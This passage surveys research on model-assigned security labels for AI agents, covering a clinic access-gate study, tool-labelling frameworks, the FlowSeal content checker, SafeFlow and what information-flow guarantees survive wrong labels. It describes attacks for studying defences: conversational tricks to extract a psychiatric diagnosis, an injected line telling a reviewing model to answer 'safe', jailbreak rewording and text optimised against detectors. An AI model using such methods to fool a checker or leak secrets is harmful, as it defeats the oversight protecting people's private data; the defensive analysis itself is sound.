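*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) measured how model-written labels affect access decisions. The study simulated a clinic in which a gate made of ordinary code stands between a language model and the document store. The gate ignores the wording of a request and reads two fields of the document's label, a sensitivity tier (such as internal, financial or clinical) and an access list of roles (such as doctor and nurse). For a document about a patient, the person asking must hold a listed role and have a recorded relationship with that patient.

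The researchers labelled 105 synthetic documents by hand and had 24 simulated people each request every document, for a total of 2,520 requests. With these labels, the gate decided every request as intended, allowing 259 and refusing 2,261. Models then labelled the documents while the gate, the roles and the recorded relationships stayed the same, so every changed decision came from a label. Each of seven configurations, drawn from six models, labelled the whole set five times from identical prompts. The first four columns of figures below come from the first run.

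| Configuration | Tier right | Access list right | Forbidden requests allowed | Permitted requests refused | Decisions that changed between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Opus 4.8, no extended reasoning | 83% | 57% | 44 | 27 | 108 |
| Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 | 96 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 30% | 39 | 28 | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 | 28 |
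| GPT-5.4-nano | 82% | 69% | 16 | 36 | 13 |

The two kinds of error are shares of very different totals, though they look similar in size. The gate wrongly allowed 0.4% to 2.8% of the requests it should have refused and wrongly refused 10% to 39% of those it should have allowed. Staff at this clinic would therefore notice the refusals long before anyone noticed a leak.

The leak counts were also low in large part because access depended on relationships that people had recorded by hand. GPT-5.4 got fewer than a quarter of the access lists right but caused only nine wrong disclosures. Wrongly adding "nurse" to a list causes a leak only if some nurse also has a recorded relationship with that patient. A company drive that does not check relationships would probably leak more from the same labelling errors.

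The results for tiers are less impressive than they look, because the prompt told the models each document's type, and 19 of the 21 types occur with only one tier. The type alone determines the tier of 90 documents, so a lookup table with one row per type would have got at least 86% right, and no model did better. Most of the remaining errors were on records that contain both clinical and financial material. The labelling scheme requires the model to choose one tier for such a record, whereas a lattice would assign the join of the two labels.

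Restoring the hand-written fields one at a time showed that the access list caused every wrong disclosure. Thornton and colleagues argue that a better model would not solve this, because a document's content does not determine who may read it. A clinical note shows that a patient has diabetes, but not whether the clinic lets billing staff open clinical notes. Similarly, a model can tell from the text that the contract in the running example contains a maximum price, but not that the company's lawyer may read it and the sales team may not.

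The argument is convincing for unwritten rules but weaker where an organisation has written its rules down. The collection uses only nine access lists, and GPT-5.4-mini reproduced 80% of them from general guidance. If the clinic had a table of which roles may read each kind of record, the model would only need to identify the kind, and ordinary code could look up the roles. Thornton and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a similar division in which a model drafts the descriptive fields and an accountable person approves the access list.

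The labels also varied when the labelling was repeated. Each configuration gave the same tier in all five runs for 87% to 99% of documents, but the same access list for only 26% to 91%. With Opus 4.8, the number of forbidden requests allowed ranged from 34 to 57, depending on which run the clinic kept. Configurations with more stable decisions were not necessarily safer. GPT-5.4-nano changed the fewest decisions, 13, but nine of them were on requests that the policy forbids. GPT-5.4 changed 40, none of them on forbidden requests. The comparison between companies is unreliable here because the OpenAI models ran with random sampling turned down as far as the service allowed, while the Anthropic models ran at their default settings.

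A majority vote over Opus 4.8's five runs still allowed 33 forbidden requests, only slightly fewer than its best single run. For Sonnet 5, the vote allowed 66, more than any of its five runs. Voting removes errors that vary at random between runs, but it keeps errors that most runs share, as when a model tends to add the same unauthorised role.

All the accuracy figures depend on labels from a single annotator, so some of the "errors" may be cases on which two people would disagree. The instability figures don't have this weakness, since they compare each model only with itself. The documents are synthetic and come from one domain. A model wrote their text from the labels, which if anything made the tiers easier to recover. The study also assumes that everybody acts in good faith, so no document contains text written to mislead the labeller, as a hostile web page might.

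### Labelling tools and program code

An agent has far fewer tools than documents, so people can check the labels a model gives to tools. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a framework that attaches five attributes to each tool: what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether its output is private, and whether its output is trustworthy. Fixed policies refer to these attributes. In a test of automatic labelling, OpenAI's o1 and human annotators independently labelled 80 tools from their descriptions.

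The study reports agreement as Cohen's κ, which discounts the matches that two labellers would produce by chance. If pₒ is the observed share of matching labels and pₑ is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A κ of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

| Attribute | κ between model and people |
|---|---|
| What the tool acts on | 1.0000 |
| Trustworthiness of output | 0.9217 |
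| Type of action | 0.8884 |
| Privacy of output | 0.8723 |
| Sensitivity of the operation | 0.7670 |
| All attributes together | 0.9456 |

The overall κ is higher than four of the five separate values, probably because pooling mixes labels from different vocabularies. A label such as "read" can never match one such as "low", so the expected share of chance matches falls and κ rises. The separate values measure agreement better, and the lowest is for sensitivity, on which most of SEAgent's policies depend.

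One disagreement concerned a tool that opens a web address in a browser. The annotators labelled it moderate sensitivity because an attacker could use it to send the user to a phishing page, but the model labelled it low. An error like this matters more than the average suggests, because SEAgent's rules against injected instructions cover only tools of moderate or high sensitivity. The model's label would have exempted the browser tool from those rules at every call.

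Ji and colleagues conclude that developers can adopt most model labels after a light human review, which seems reasonable for 80 tools with five labels each. SEAgent stopped every attack in their security tests, but those tests used the human label wherever it differed from the model's. The result therefore applies to the policies with corrected labels, not with the model's own.

People also label sources too leniently. In a test of ordinary tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked two, both because the agent had consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest that a real deployment could avoid this by labelling the Wikipedia tool as trusted. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so removing these two false alarms this way would also let attackers' edits pass as trusted data.

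Tracing how hostile text got into an application requires labels on its program code too. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) presents a tracing tool that uses labels for which functions in the source code exchange data with the outside world and which use the application's own stores. The distinction is not always obvious, since a call to a remote database may retrieve the application's own chat history. A model drafts the label for each call, with supporting lines of code, and a person reviews it. The permitted labels include "unresolved", for cases where the evidence is inconclusive.

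Four participants each spent ten minutes labelling functions by hand and ten minutes reviewing the model's reports on different functions. With the reports, they worked 15% to 75% faster and were 88.9% to 100% accurate, compared with roughly 38% to 92% by hand. Four people are too few to establish the size of the gain, but the result shows that unaided human labelling is an imperfect standard too. The "unresolved" answer would also suit security labels. A pipeline could give the most restrictive label to anything the model marks that way and send it to a person. If the model were forced to guess instead, the pipeline could not distinguish its guesses from its confident answers.

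### Judging a release

APPA, the branching agent system described earlier, allows a language model to approve blocked calls. In the clinic study, Thornton and colleagues ran a small test of this type of decision. They gave the seven configurations the facts of 214 information flows from court cases under HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of health records, but not the relevant articles of the law. The most accurate configuration agreed with the courts on 87.8% of the flows but permitted 11 of the 20 that the law prohibits. Fewer than one in ten flows were prohibited, so a model could miss most of them and still have a high overall score.

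A judge's task is easier if it only has to detect whether a text contains something secret, and not whether the recipient should have it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) uses such a judge in FlowSeal, a defence for personal assistants. FlowSeal keeps a register of sensitive records and their owners, and tracks which records the agent has read. Ordinary code intercepts every outgoing message or edit. It allows the message or edit if the owner has approved the recipient, and refuses it if the recipient is on a blocked list. For any other recipient, it calls a separate model, the content checker.

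The checker receives the full text of the tracked records and the proposed output, but nothing from the agent's conversation. It must answer with one word, "safe" or "blocked". Its instructions are to block any output that reveals, confirms, denies, paraphrases or summarises a record. Because it has the records, it can catch leaks that a filter seeing only the outgoing text would miss. For example, "the usual Tuesday appointment" looks harmless without a record of what happens on Tuesdays.

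In the contract example, the checker should pass a question about the supplier's opening hours even though the agent has read the contract. It should block the delivery dates, which come from the contract, unless the owner authorises their release. The checker therefore corrects labels that are too restrictive and leaves deliberate releases to people. FlowSeal's security theorem holds only if the checker never wrongly answers "safe".

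Shim and colleagues tested FlowSeal against attempts to extract secrets through ordinary conversation. In one scenario, Jane's agent knows Mark's psychiatric diagnosis, and his former wife Emily wants it. Emily can share a page with a blank section for Jane's professional notes, which looks like a request for help with a document. She can also list true and false statements about Mark and ask the agent to delete the false ones, which confirms the rest. A third method uses an email with instructions to reply only "completed" and a shared page with instructions to write down the details.

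These methods extracted 52.2%, 75.6% and 43.8% of the sensitive items when the defence was written instructions to the agent, compared with 0.5%, 2.3% and 2.2% when it was FlowSeal. The extraction rate against FlowSeal never exceeded 3.3% in any of the study's attack sets.

These figures describe the whole system, not just the checker, since a leak also requires the agent to attempt one. Replacing the checker with a fixed answer shows its contribution more clearly. The table shows results for the shared-page attack and harmless tasks.

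| Content checker | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always answers "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Always answers "blocked" | 1.3% | 0% |

The checker removed about 98% of the leaks seen without it, but lowered the task completion rate by seven percentage points. Differences of around one point mean little because the leak counts depend on another model's classifications, and changing that model moved FlowSeal's result between 0.5% and 1.0%. This dependence may also explain why a checker that blocks everything appears to leak more than one that doesn't block everything.

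FlowSeal was much less successful when disclosure was the right outcome. In a variant where the owner agrees to every consent request, only 32.7% of authorised disclosures went through, compared with 61% to 86% under the other defences. The agent asked for consent less often, so it withheld some information that it would have been allowed to send.

Shim and colleagues name paraphrase as the checker's main weakness. FlowSeal leaked nothing in their test on live Gmail and Notion accounts, but the test counted only facts that appeared word for word, so it could not have detected paraphrased leaks. They also describe an untested attack that spreads one fact over several harmless-looking messages. The checker receives all the source records but examines each output separately, the same weakness that lets repeated small releases defeat a limit on each release.

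In the same paper, Shim and colleagues wrongly state that the language model carries out all of FIDES's policy enforcement, which would expose FIDES to their attacks. Costa and colleagues describe a deterministic check that ordinary software performs before each tool call. With correct labels and a reader check on the shared page, FIDES would stop Jane's agent from writing there after it had read the diagnosis, whether or not the model recognised the request as an attempt to extract a secret. FIDES would also block a harmless note, which is the problem FlowSeal's checker addresses. Shim and colleagues did not run FIDES in their tests.

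### Evidence from a model, a decision from a rule

*SafeFlow*, a multi-agent system in which labels follow every message, gives the model a smaller role. The model reads requests and messages, identifies which of seven labels apply, and quotes the words that support each one. Two labels mark protected sources, such as passwords. Four mark actions that are hard to undo, such as sending data outside or deleting files, and one marks attempts to change the agents' instructions. The system holds every hard-to-undo action until fixed rules have examined the whole chain of steps that led to it. It releases the action only if the task needs it, the target is authorised, and the chain matches no forbidden pattern.

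On 440 harmful tasks from four existing tests, 12.7% of attacks succeeded against SafeFlow, compared with 69.3% without a defence. SafeFlow wrongly stopped 4.6% to 7.2% of harmless tasks. Three defences in which models judge prompts and pending actions directly let through 27.5% to 45.7% of attacks and also completed fewer harmless tasks. These results favour fixed rules, but the comparison is uneven because those three defences did not use the record of messages between agents that SafeFlow's rules depend on.

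The remaining 12.7% is high for a system whose final decision involves no model. One reason is that the rules depend on the model's report. If the model misses a password in a file, the file gets no label, the rules find no protected source in the chain, and the message goes out. SafeFlow holds an action if the model returns a label outside the permitted set, but not if a well-formed report omits a label. The clinic's gate handles this case better because it refuses any request it cannot positively allow.

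Increasing the number of labels from four to fourteen reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 22.1% to 8.9%, but raised the share of harmless tasks wrongly stopped from 5.4% to 7.4%. When only three of the seven standard labels were passed between agents, the attack success rate rose back to 22.8%, about the same as with the four-label set.

### Judges facing new attacks

An error rate measured on known attacks may be a poor guide to how a defence will handle the next one. An automated search produced the written defence that Emily's methods defeated. In that search, one model kept improving the attacks, and the defender's instructions were then rewritten to stop them. Shim and colleagues tested three successive versions. The table gives the percentage of sensitive items leaked.

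| Attack | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating the owner to give consent (known during the search) | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Shared page with a section to fill in | 31.8 | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| Deleting the false entries from a list | 54.7 | 75.6 | 69.7 |
| Request and disclosure in separate channels | 13.3 | 43.8 | 39.7 |

Each successive version resisted the known attack better, but the later two did worse than the first against all three new attacks. The second version requires strict identity checks and consent when the agent receives a request for information. The agent did not regard filling in a shared page as answering a request, so it never started the checks. Code that intercepts every outgoing message avoids this failure because it runs whether or not the agent recognises a request.

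SafeFlow's results also worsened under attacks aimed at its evidence. Hiding the signs of a protected source, splitting the work among more agents, or disguising the tool and its target raised attack success from 12.7% to between 20.9% and 24.5%. Rewording the harmful requests with a published jailbreak, a method for getting a model to ignore its safety training, raised it to 32.3%. Text addressed to the judging model did less harm. A false claim that somebody had authorised the action raised attack success to 15.4%, which suggests that not letting the model make the final decision limits what such text can achieve.

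FlowSeal has no comparable result, because Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their threat model. Its checker never reads the attacker's conversation, but it does read the proposed output. A supplier's web page could contain text telling the agent to add a sentence to its email that instructs any reviewing model to answer "safe". The low leak rates, though good evidence about people who ask misleading questions, don't show how the checker would handle this attack.

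Attackers can also keep trying. Ji and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers got past trained detectors by optimising their text against them. Even without optimisation, repeated attempts can succeed. If a judge misses 2% of forbidden messages, and each miss is independent, an attacker who submits ten different versions has an 18% chance of getting at least one through. With a hundred versions, the chance is 87%.

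## What the guarantees become when labels are wrong

If a classifier misses 2% of a company's secret documents, the noninterference theorems still hold, but they protect fewer secrets because they take the labels as given. Costa and colleagues assume that data has labels, which the agent's tools attach to their results. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* also treats the tools' implementations as trusted, and therefore any labelling code they contain.

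### The argument from assigned labels

Take an observer at level m and a secret that this observer should not learn.

1. Noninterference compares two runs whose inputs look the same to the observer. The inputs may differ only in data whose assigned label does not flow to m.
2. If the secret's assigned label does not flow to m, changing the secret produces such a pair, so the observer sees the same results, or the same distribution of results.
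3. If the assigned label does flow to m, changing the secret produces inputs that the definition treats as visibly different, and the theorem makes no claim about them.
4. Therefore, the theorem protects the secret from this observer only if its assigned label does not flow to m, whatever its correct label is.

The theorem does not rule out a leak of a secret that lacks this protection, though the agent may never read the secret or send it anywhere.

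Some guarantees hold even when labels are wrong. With three levels L ⊑ M ⊑ H, a document labeled M that should be H is still protected from an observer at L, though not from one at M. Kravchenko and colleagues prove a similar result for software that assigns labels in APPA (Proposition 3). If every label the software returns is at least as restrictive as the correct one, any check that passes would also pass with the correct labels.

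Over-labelling therefore costs utility, not secrecy. The agent can't send a harmless text that somebody marked secret, or it has to ask for an approval that it should not need. (There is one indirect cost to secrecy: an agent that stops more often has a weaker termination-insensitive guarantee, as explained earlier.)

When a label is a set of readers, the same wrong label can be too permissive for one reader and too restrictive for another. If the correct readers of the contract are the user and the lawyer, but a classifier returns the user and the sales team, the contract is under-labelled for the sales team and over-labelled for the lawyer. Whether a label is restrictive enough therefore has to be checked separately for each observer.

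The same argument applies to integrity, with "untrusted" in place of "secret". If an attacker's web page is mislabeled T, the theorem doesn't cover how the page affects trusted actions, whereas mislabeling a colleague's memo U only prevents the agent from acting on it.

When one half of a label is wrong, the other half can still block a release. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels the contract public. A summary of the contract and the supplier's page then has the label (U, L) instead of (U, H), so it passes the confidentiality check, but the integrity check still blocks the email to the supplier. If the contract's label is right and the page is wrongly labeled trusted, the summary has the label (T, H), and only the confidentiality check blocks the email. Under the policy that requires a call to pass either check, one wrong label is enough to release the summary, while the policy that requires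 both releases it only if both labels are wrong. If each label has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chances of release are about 4% and 0.04%. If the agent has read only the contract, one wrong label is enough even under the stricter policy, because the email is then labeled (T, L) and passes both checks.

### One secret in two documents

Suppose the company's maximum price appears in the contract, which is labelled H, and also in an old negotiation memo that the classifier has labelled L. The theorem does not protect the price, because it applies only to pairs of inputs that look the same at L, the supplier's level. Two inputs with different prices would also have different memos.

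The theorem now guarantees only that changing the contract while the memo stays fixed has no effect on what the supplier sees. This does not protect the price in the contract, because labels apply to documents rather than to the facts they contain. In general, the theorem protects a secret s from an observer at m only if no document whose contents depend on s has an assigned label that flows to m. This includes documents that never state the secret, such as a budget spreadsheet from which someone could calculate the price.

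Whether the price leaks depends on what else the agent reads. An agent that reads only the memo can email the price to the supplier and pass every confidentiality check. If the contract is in the same conversation, the join raises the conversation's label to H and the check blocks the email. This protection is accidental, and it is lost if the agent reads the contract in a separate branch.

### When the classifier's verdict varies

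A language model may label the same document differently on different occasions, so it misses a label with some probability. This gives a weaker guarantee, which follows from noninterference in a few steps.

Suppose the maximum price is either s₀ or s₁, and the pipeline runs once with each. Let r be all the random choices the classifier makes, with the same r in both runs. We call r bad if it makes the classifier under-label the secret in at least one run. Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the distributions of what the observer sees under s₀ and s₁, and assume for now that every run finishes.

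For any r that is not bad, the secret has a label above the observer's level in both runs. The two inputs then look the same, and noninterference makes the observer's distributions equal. For a bad r, the distributions may be completely different, but the statistical distance between them is at most 1. Averaging over r gives

distance(μ₀, μ₁) ≤ P(r is bad) ≤ ε₀ + ε₁

where ε₀ and ε₁ are the probabilities that the classifier misses the secret when the price is s₀ and when it is s₁. Real runs make their own random choices. Pairing them is only a step in the proof, and it doesn't change either distribution.

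If some runs don't finish, the bound that Garby and colleagues proved for compatible subdistributions applies to every r that is not bad. Averaging again adds its term:

distance(μ₀, μ₁) ≤ P(r is bad) + (div(μ₀) + div(μ₁)) / 2

As before, this covers the results of finished runs and not what an observer could infer from a run that never ends.

The derivation rests on four assumptions:

- The pipeline satisfies noninterference for the assigned labels. Explicit secrecy, which FIDES guarantees, is not enough, because different secrets may lead to different tool calls that the observer can see.
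- A miss counts if any document that depends on the secret is under-labelled, as the memo was.
- The secret does not affect the labels on other documents. A classifier that labels each document separately meets this condition, but one that labels a whole folder in a single prompt may not.
- The probabilities ε₀ and ε₁ are for these particular documents. An average over a collection cannot replace them.

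Suppose both probabilities are 2%. If every run finishes, the distance is at most 0.04, and an observer guessing between two equally likely prices is right at most 52% of the time. This bound averages over runs where the classifier catches the contract and the observer learns nothing, and runs where it misses the contract and the observer may read the exact price in an email.

A company that labels each document once and stores the result risks a wrong label only once per document. The stored label then determines whether every later run protects the contract. Thornton and colleagues point out that labelling a record at each request instead makes access to it vary between requests, so someone who is refused can ask again.

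### What an error rate describes

A deterministic classifier's probability of error on a given document is either 0 or 1. If it catches the contract at both prices, the bound is 0 and the theorem applies in full; otherwise the bound is at least 1 and rules nothing out.

The bound fails even when only one price causes a miss. Suppose the classifier recognises seven-digit prices as sensitive but not six-digit ones. The agent then blocks the email if the price is €1,050,000 and sends it if the price is €950,000, so an outsider can tell the two prices apart by whether the email arrives.

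A 2% miss rate means that such a classifier misses two in every hundred secret documents of the kind it was tested on. The rate doesn't identify which ones, so an owner who wants to know whether one contract is safe has to check that contract's label.

Random sampling doesn't remove this problem, because error probabilities still differ between documents. In the clinic study by Thornton and colleagues, Opus 4.8 gave the same access list in all five runs for 56% of the documents. For most of those, the chance of an error was probably close to 0 or 1.

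### How errors add up

Even a low error rate matters in a large collection. As an example, suppose there are only two levels, L and H, and a classifier misses 2% of secret documents and wrongly marks 5% of harmless ones as secret, with independent errors. The chance that it misses at least one of n secret documents is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. If an agent puts all n in a single conversation, the conversation's label is too low only if the classifier misses every one, which has probability 0.02ⁿ. If the agent instead puts n harmless documents in a conversation, the chance that at least one false alarm restricts it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

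| Documents | Secret, handled separately: at least one missed | Secret, in one conversation: its label is too low | Harmless, in one conversation: its label is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.0008% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 18.3% | Practically zero | 40.1% |
| 50 | 63.6% | Practically zero | 92.3% |

The last two columns differ because the join lets one correct H cover every secret document that the classifier missed. With three secret documents, the chance that it misses all of them is 0.02³, or 0.000008. But one mistaken H is also enough to restrict fifty harmless documents.

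Methods that reduce label creep therefore also remove some protection against missed labels. In FIDES, a contract wrongly labelled (T, L) goes straight into the planning conversation. If the agent hides or isolates every correctly labelled secret, the conversation stays at (T, L), and its label does not protect the contract. An agent that isolates its data well gets more work done, but it depends more on each label being right.

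When labels are sets of readers, a correct label on one document may only partly protect a mislabeled document in the same conversation. Suppose a finance report is correctly labeled {user, finance director}, and the classifier has wrongly marked a contract as readable by anyone. A conversation containing both has the label {user, finance director}. This label keeps the contract from a supplier but not from the finance director, who should not read it either.

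### Shared blind spots, new documents and attackers

The table's figures depend on independent errors and fixed rates, and real classifiers provide neither.

Suppose 2% of secret documents are contracts that follow one unusual template, and the classifier misses all of these and catches everything else. The overall miss rate is still 2%. But if three contracts in a conversation share a template, the chance that the classifier misses all three is 2%, which is 2,500 times what it would be if misses were independent. For fifty contracts that share a template, the chance of at least one miss is 2%, compared with 63.6% if misses were independent, but if the classifier misses one, it misses all fifty. The expected number of misses is one in either case.

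Errors of this kind are common enough that researchers design around them. Xu and colleagues studied which inputs a model call uses and observed that the true flows at one place in a program share a prompt template and tend to be missed together. Shared errors also caused the majority votes to fail in the clinic study.

A classifier's error rate also changes with the data. A classifier tested on a company's English contracts may make more errors when the company starts working with a supplier in another country, and nobody will know the new rate until someone checks a sample of its labels.

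Attackers are the hardest case because they choose the input. A 2% miss rate on ordinary web pages means little if an attacker can write fifty pages, test them against a similar classifier and publish the one that gets through. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares this with cryptography, which also relies on components that can fail with some probability. A cryptographic system has a stated bound on that probability, which rests on the assumed hardness of a mathematical problem and holds even when the attacker chooses the messages. A language model used as a security component has no such bound. Nor can the error rates of two models simply be multiplied, because attackers can optimise one part of their text against each model and then combine the parts.

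Mislabeling is a greater danger for integrity labels than for confidentiality labels. An attacker may have written a web page to fool the classifier that judges whether it is trustworthy, whereas nobody wrote the company's own contract to fool a classifier. Ordinary code should therefore set integrity labels based on where the data came from, not what it contains. A digital signature can strengthen the evidence of origin, although *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that a signature establishes who sent something, not whether it is safe or correct.

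### Choosing the error rate in advance

Calibrated labelling lets a developer set a limit on errors and uses checked examples to enforce it. Xu and colleagues apply one such method to flows through a model call. The method works with any score, so a developer could also use it for documents.

Suppose a classifier scores each document, giving higher scores to those that seem more secret. The developer collects n documents known to be secret and sorts their scores. For a chosen miss rate α, let k be α(n + 1), rounded down. The k-th smallest score becomes the threshold, and the pipeline labels a document L only if it scores below that threshold. With 999 secret documents and α = 1%, k is 10.

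The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 999 known secret documents and one new secret document is equally likely. The classifier misses the new document only if its score is among the ten lowest of the thousand, which has a probability of at most 10/1,000, or 1%. This bound holds even for a poor classifier, but such a classifier gives some secrets very low scores, which lowers the threshold until the pipeline labels almost everything secret. With fewer than 99 known secrets, k is 0, and the pipeline can't label anything public.

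Documents built on the same template would break exchangeability if each counted as a separate example. Xu and colleagues avoid this by grouping related repositories into families and drawing one example from each. When they calibrated their tool on one collection of programs and tested it on another, it still missed about 1% of true flows, fewer than several of the methods they compared it with. Exchangeability can therefore fail without much damage, but a developer has to test how much damage it does.

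A limit on the overall violation rate can also allow a much higher rate in one group. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines this for the arguments of tool calls, such as recipients, passwords and message texts. In the paper, an argument is violated if untrusted text changed it against the user's intent. If one kind of argument makes up a share p of the total, an overall limit of α allows a violation rate of up to α/p for that kind. Arguments that set the target of an action made up about 12% of the paper's data, so an overall limit of 1% allows a rate of up to about 8% for them.

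The problem was worse in practice than this figure suggests. In a test with an overall limit of 10%, a controller kept total violations to 2.9% while letting through every target that the attacker had changed. Rahman and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for each kind of argument. But the smallest limit that n examples can support is 1/(n + 1), and their calibration sets contained at most 22 passwords and other credentials. The smallest possible limit for credentials, averaged over repeated splits of the data, ranged from about 7% to 64%, depending on the model. Rahman and colleagues pool such rare kinds with other high-risk arguments, so the limit for that group is again an average across different kinds. A company would have the same difficulty with its rarest documents, such as merger plans, which may also be its most sensitive.

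Another method avoids exchangeability by starting from a fixed collection. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, combine labels from a model with labels from human experts:

1. The model labels every document and gives an uncertainty score for each label.
2. Experts label a random sample, which gives an upper estimate of how many errors the model makes below each level of uncertainty.
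3. Experts label every document above the level at which the estimated errors would exceed the limit.

The share of wrong labels in the whole collection is then at most the chosen limit, with a chosen probability such as 95%. Because the documents are fixed and only the procedure is random, the limit holds even if an attacker wrote some of the documents, as long as the attacker cannot predict the sample and the experts are right. It does not cover documents that arrive later.

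The limit applies to the share of wrong labels among all documents, so the share of secret documents that are mislabeled can be much higher. In a drive of 10,000 documents, a 1% limit allows up to 100 wrong labels, and nobody knows which labels those are. If only 500 of the documents are secret and all 100 errors are missed secrets, the classifier has missed a fifth of the company's secrets.

*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that limits errors among the labels it accepts and leaves the rest to people or stronger models. It accepts new labels that are much more certain than the known mistakes in a small checked sample. In a test on hard mathematics problems with an error limit of 5%, 4.72% of the accepted answers were wrong, compared with 11.32% for another method.

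A developer could apply this method only to documents that the classifier labels public, to limit the expected share of secrets among them. That share is closer to what a security officer needs to know. The limit holds on average over repeated use, so a single batch can exceed it. It also requires the checked sample and the new documents to be independent draws from the same source. A random sample of a company's existing files meets that condition for other files in the same collection, but not for pages an attacker writes later.

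Calibration therefore works well for a company's own documents but poorly for hostile ones. Even for the company's documents, it cannot show that the contract is safe. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, which certifies rates over populations, not the safety of a single call.

### When the label reveals the secret

When a classifier reads a document to choose its label, the label depends on the document's contents. Suppose the classifier marks contracts worth more than a million euros as H and smaller ones as L. If the agent refuses to send a supplier a summary of a contract, the supplier can infer that the contract is worth more than a million euros.

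LLMbda prevents this with its rule for computed labels. A program can compute a label and attach it to a value, but the labeled value also carries the labels of everything used to compute that label. If a classifier reads a document at H and classifies it as public, the verdict is at H, and so is anything the program labels with it. Moving the document to L requires declassification.

A classifier that can lower a document's provisional label is therefore declassifying, so the earlier requirements for declassification apply, including that an attacker should not be able to influence its verdict. A developer could avoid declassification by starting every document at L and letting the classifier raise the label, but then the system treats each document as public until the classifier has read it.

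Labels can vary safely if they stay above the observer's level, because the LLMbda theorem treats two values as the same to an observer who can see neither, even if their labels differ. But a program can also test a label, and the answer needs its own label. Suppose a classifier labels a contract M if its price is low and H if it is high, and a program tests whether the contract may flow to M. If the answer were public, an outsider would learn whether the price is low. Garby and colleagues therefore label the answer M, the level the program tested against. They note that an earlier design, which labelled the answer only with the program-counter label, is sound for lattices with two points but not for larger ones.

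Correct labels can also leak information. The gate in the clinic study can withhold a forbidden document silently or tell the model why it was withheld. One of its sensitivity tiers covers mental health, substance use, HIV and reproductive care. If a nurse asks for a patient's record and the refusal mentions that tier, the nurse learns that the patient has such a record. Giving the same reply for forbidden and nonexistent documents would prevent this, but honest users would then find it harder to tell when a label is wrong.

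### What wrong labels leave intact

Some properties of an information-flow system survive labelling errors because they concern how the software uses the labels it has.

The monitor still checks every call when a label is wrong. Costa and colleagues describe FIDES as enforcing a combination of explicit secrecy and safety, where safety means that no call runs if it violates the policy. With a wrong label, safety holds only relative to the label the monitor used. Rules that do not depend on labels still hold in full. For example, if the agent may email only a fixed list of addresses, an injected instruction can't send the contract to an address outside that list, even if the contract's label is wrong.

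Joins also never lower a label, so an assigned label can't fall silently. In APPA, the deployer limits how permissive a label each piece of labelling software may return. If the limit for the company's legal folder is {user, lawyer}, APPA rejects a verdict that a contract in the folder is public. This protects the contract only if the limit is right, but a person can set limits for a few dozen folders more reliably than labels for thousands of documents.

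Even when labels are wrong, each approval still covers one exact call, and no authority can exceed its mandate. However, approvals correct only over-labelling. APPA requests an approval when a label blocks a call, so a person may notice that a harmless document is over-labelled. An under-labelled contract doesn't trigger a request, because its label blocks nothing.

Because the gate in the clinic study is a fixed function of its inputs, Thornton and colleagues could trace every wrong disclosure to the access list, which someone can then correct. In a pipeline with many steps, the correction also has to reach every summary and memory derived from the document. This requires a record of each item's sources, because a joined label of H doesn't show which input it came from.

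A repair of this kind carries little risk. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* observes that narrowing the set of permitted actions still blocks everything the policy already blocked. If a policy blocks a call, raising the label on one of the call's inputs cannot unblock it. Retraining a classifier is riskier because the new version may catch the contract but miss a document that the old version caught. Neither repair can recall an email that the agent has already sent, but the owner can at least use a record of sources to find which emails contained text from the contract.

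## What happens when labels are missing

The contract in the running example may have no label, perhaps because nobody has classified the company's drive or because the tool that reads the file returns only its text. Tools often have no standard way to supply labels. In March 2026, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, still listed marks for trusted and secret data as proposals. GitHub and OpenAI had helped write these proposals after finding gaps while using the protocol in production.

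### Three treatments of an unlabelled contract

A system can give unlabelled data the most restrictive label, give it the least restrictive one, or record the label as unknown and decide later. The table compares the two fixed defaults with the correct label. In it, the system can send an email only if the recipient is permitted to read the data, and can make a payment only if the data is trusted.

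| What the agent reads without a label, and what it tries next | Correct label | Most restricted default | Public and trusted default |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract; email a summary to the company's lawyer | Allows | Blocks | Allows |
| The contract; email the maximum price to the supplier | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| The supplier's web page; pay an invoice on it | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
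| The canteen menu; email a question to the supplier | Allows | Blocks | Allows |

Treating unlabelled data as most restricted is safe, but it blocks both harmless emails. It also causes label creep, because one unlabelled menu restricts the rest of the conversation. When labels are sets of permitted readers, this default is even stricter, because the highest label permits no readers. A system that also checks replies to the user, as APPA does, could not show the user a summary of the contract.

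When unlabelled data is treated as public and trusted by default, any of it that is confidential or untrusted gets too permissive a label. Noninterference therefore does not cover the unlabelled contract, and no one is alerted to the missing label because the system does not refuse anything.

Garby and colleagues chose this default for LLMbda so that programmers need to label only secrets and untrusted data, but it can occasionally block harmless work. In their version of Fenton's program, the run stops because a secret branch would add to a public conversation. If the programmer had labelled the first prompt secret, the conversation would already have been secret and the run could have continued.

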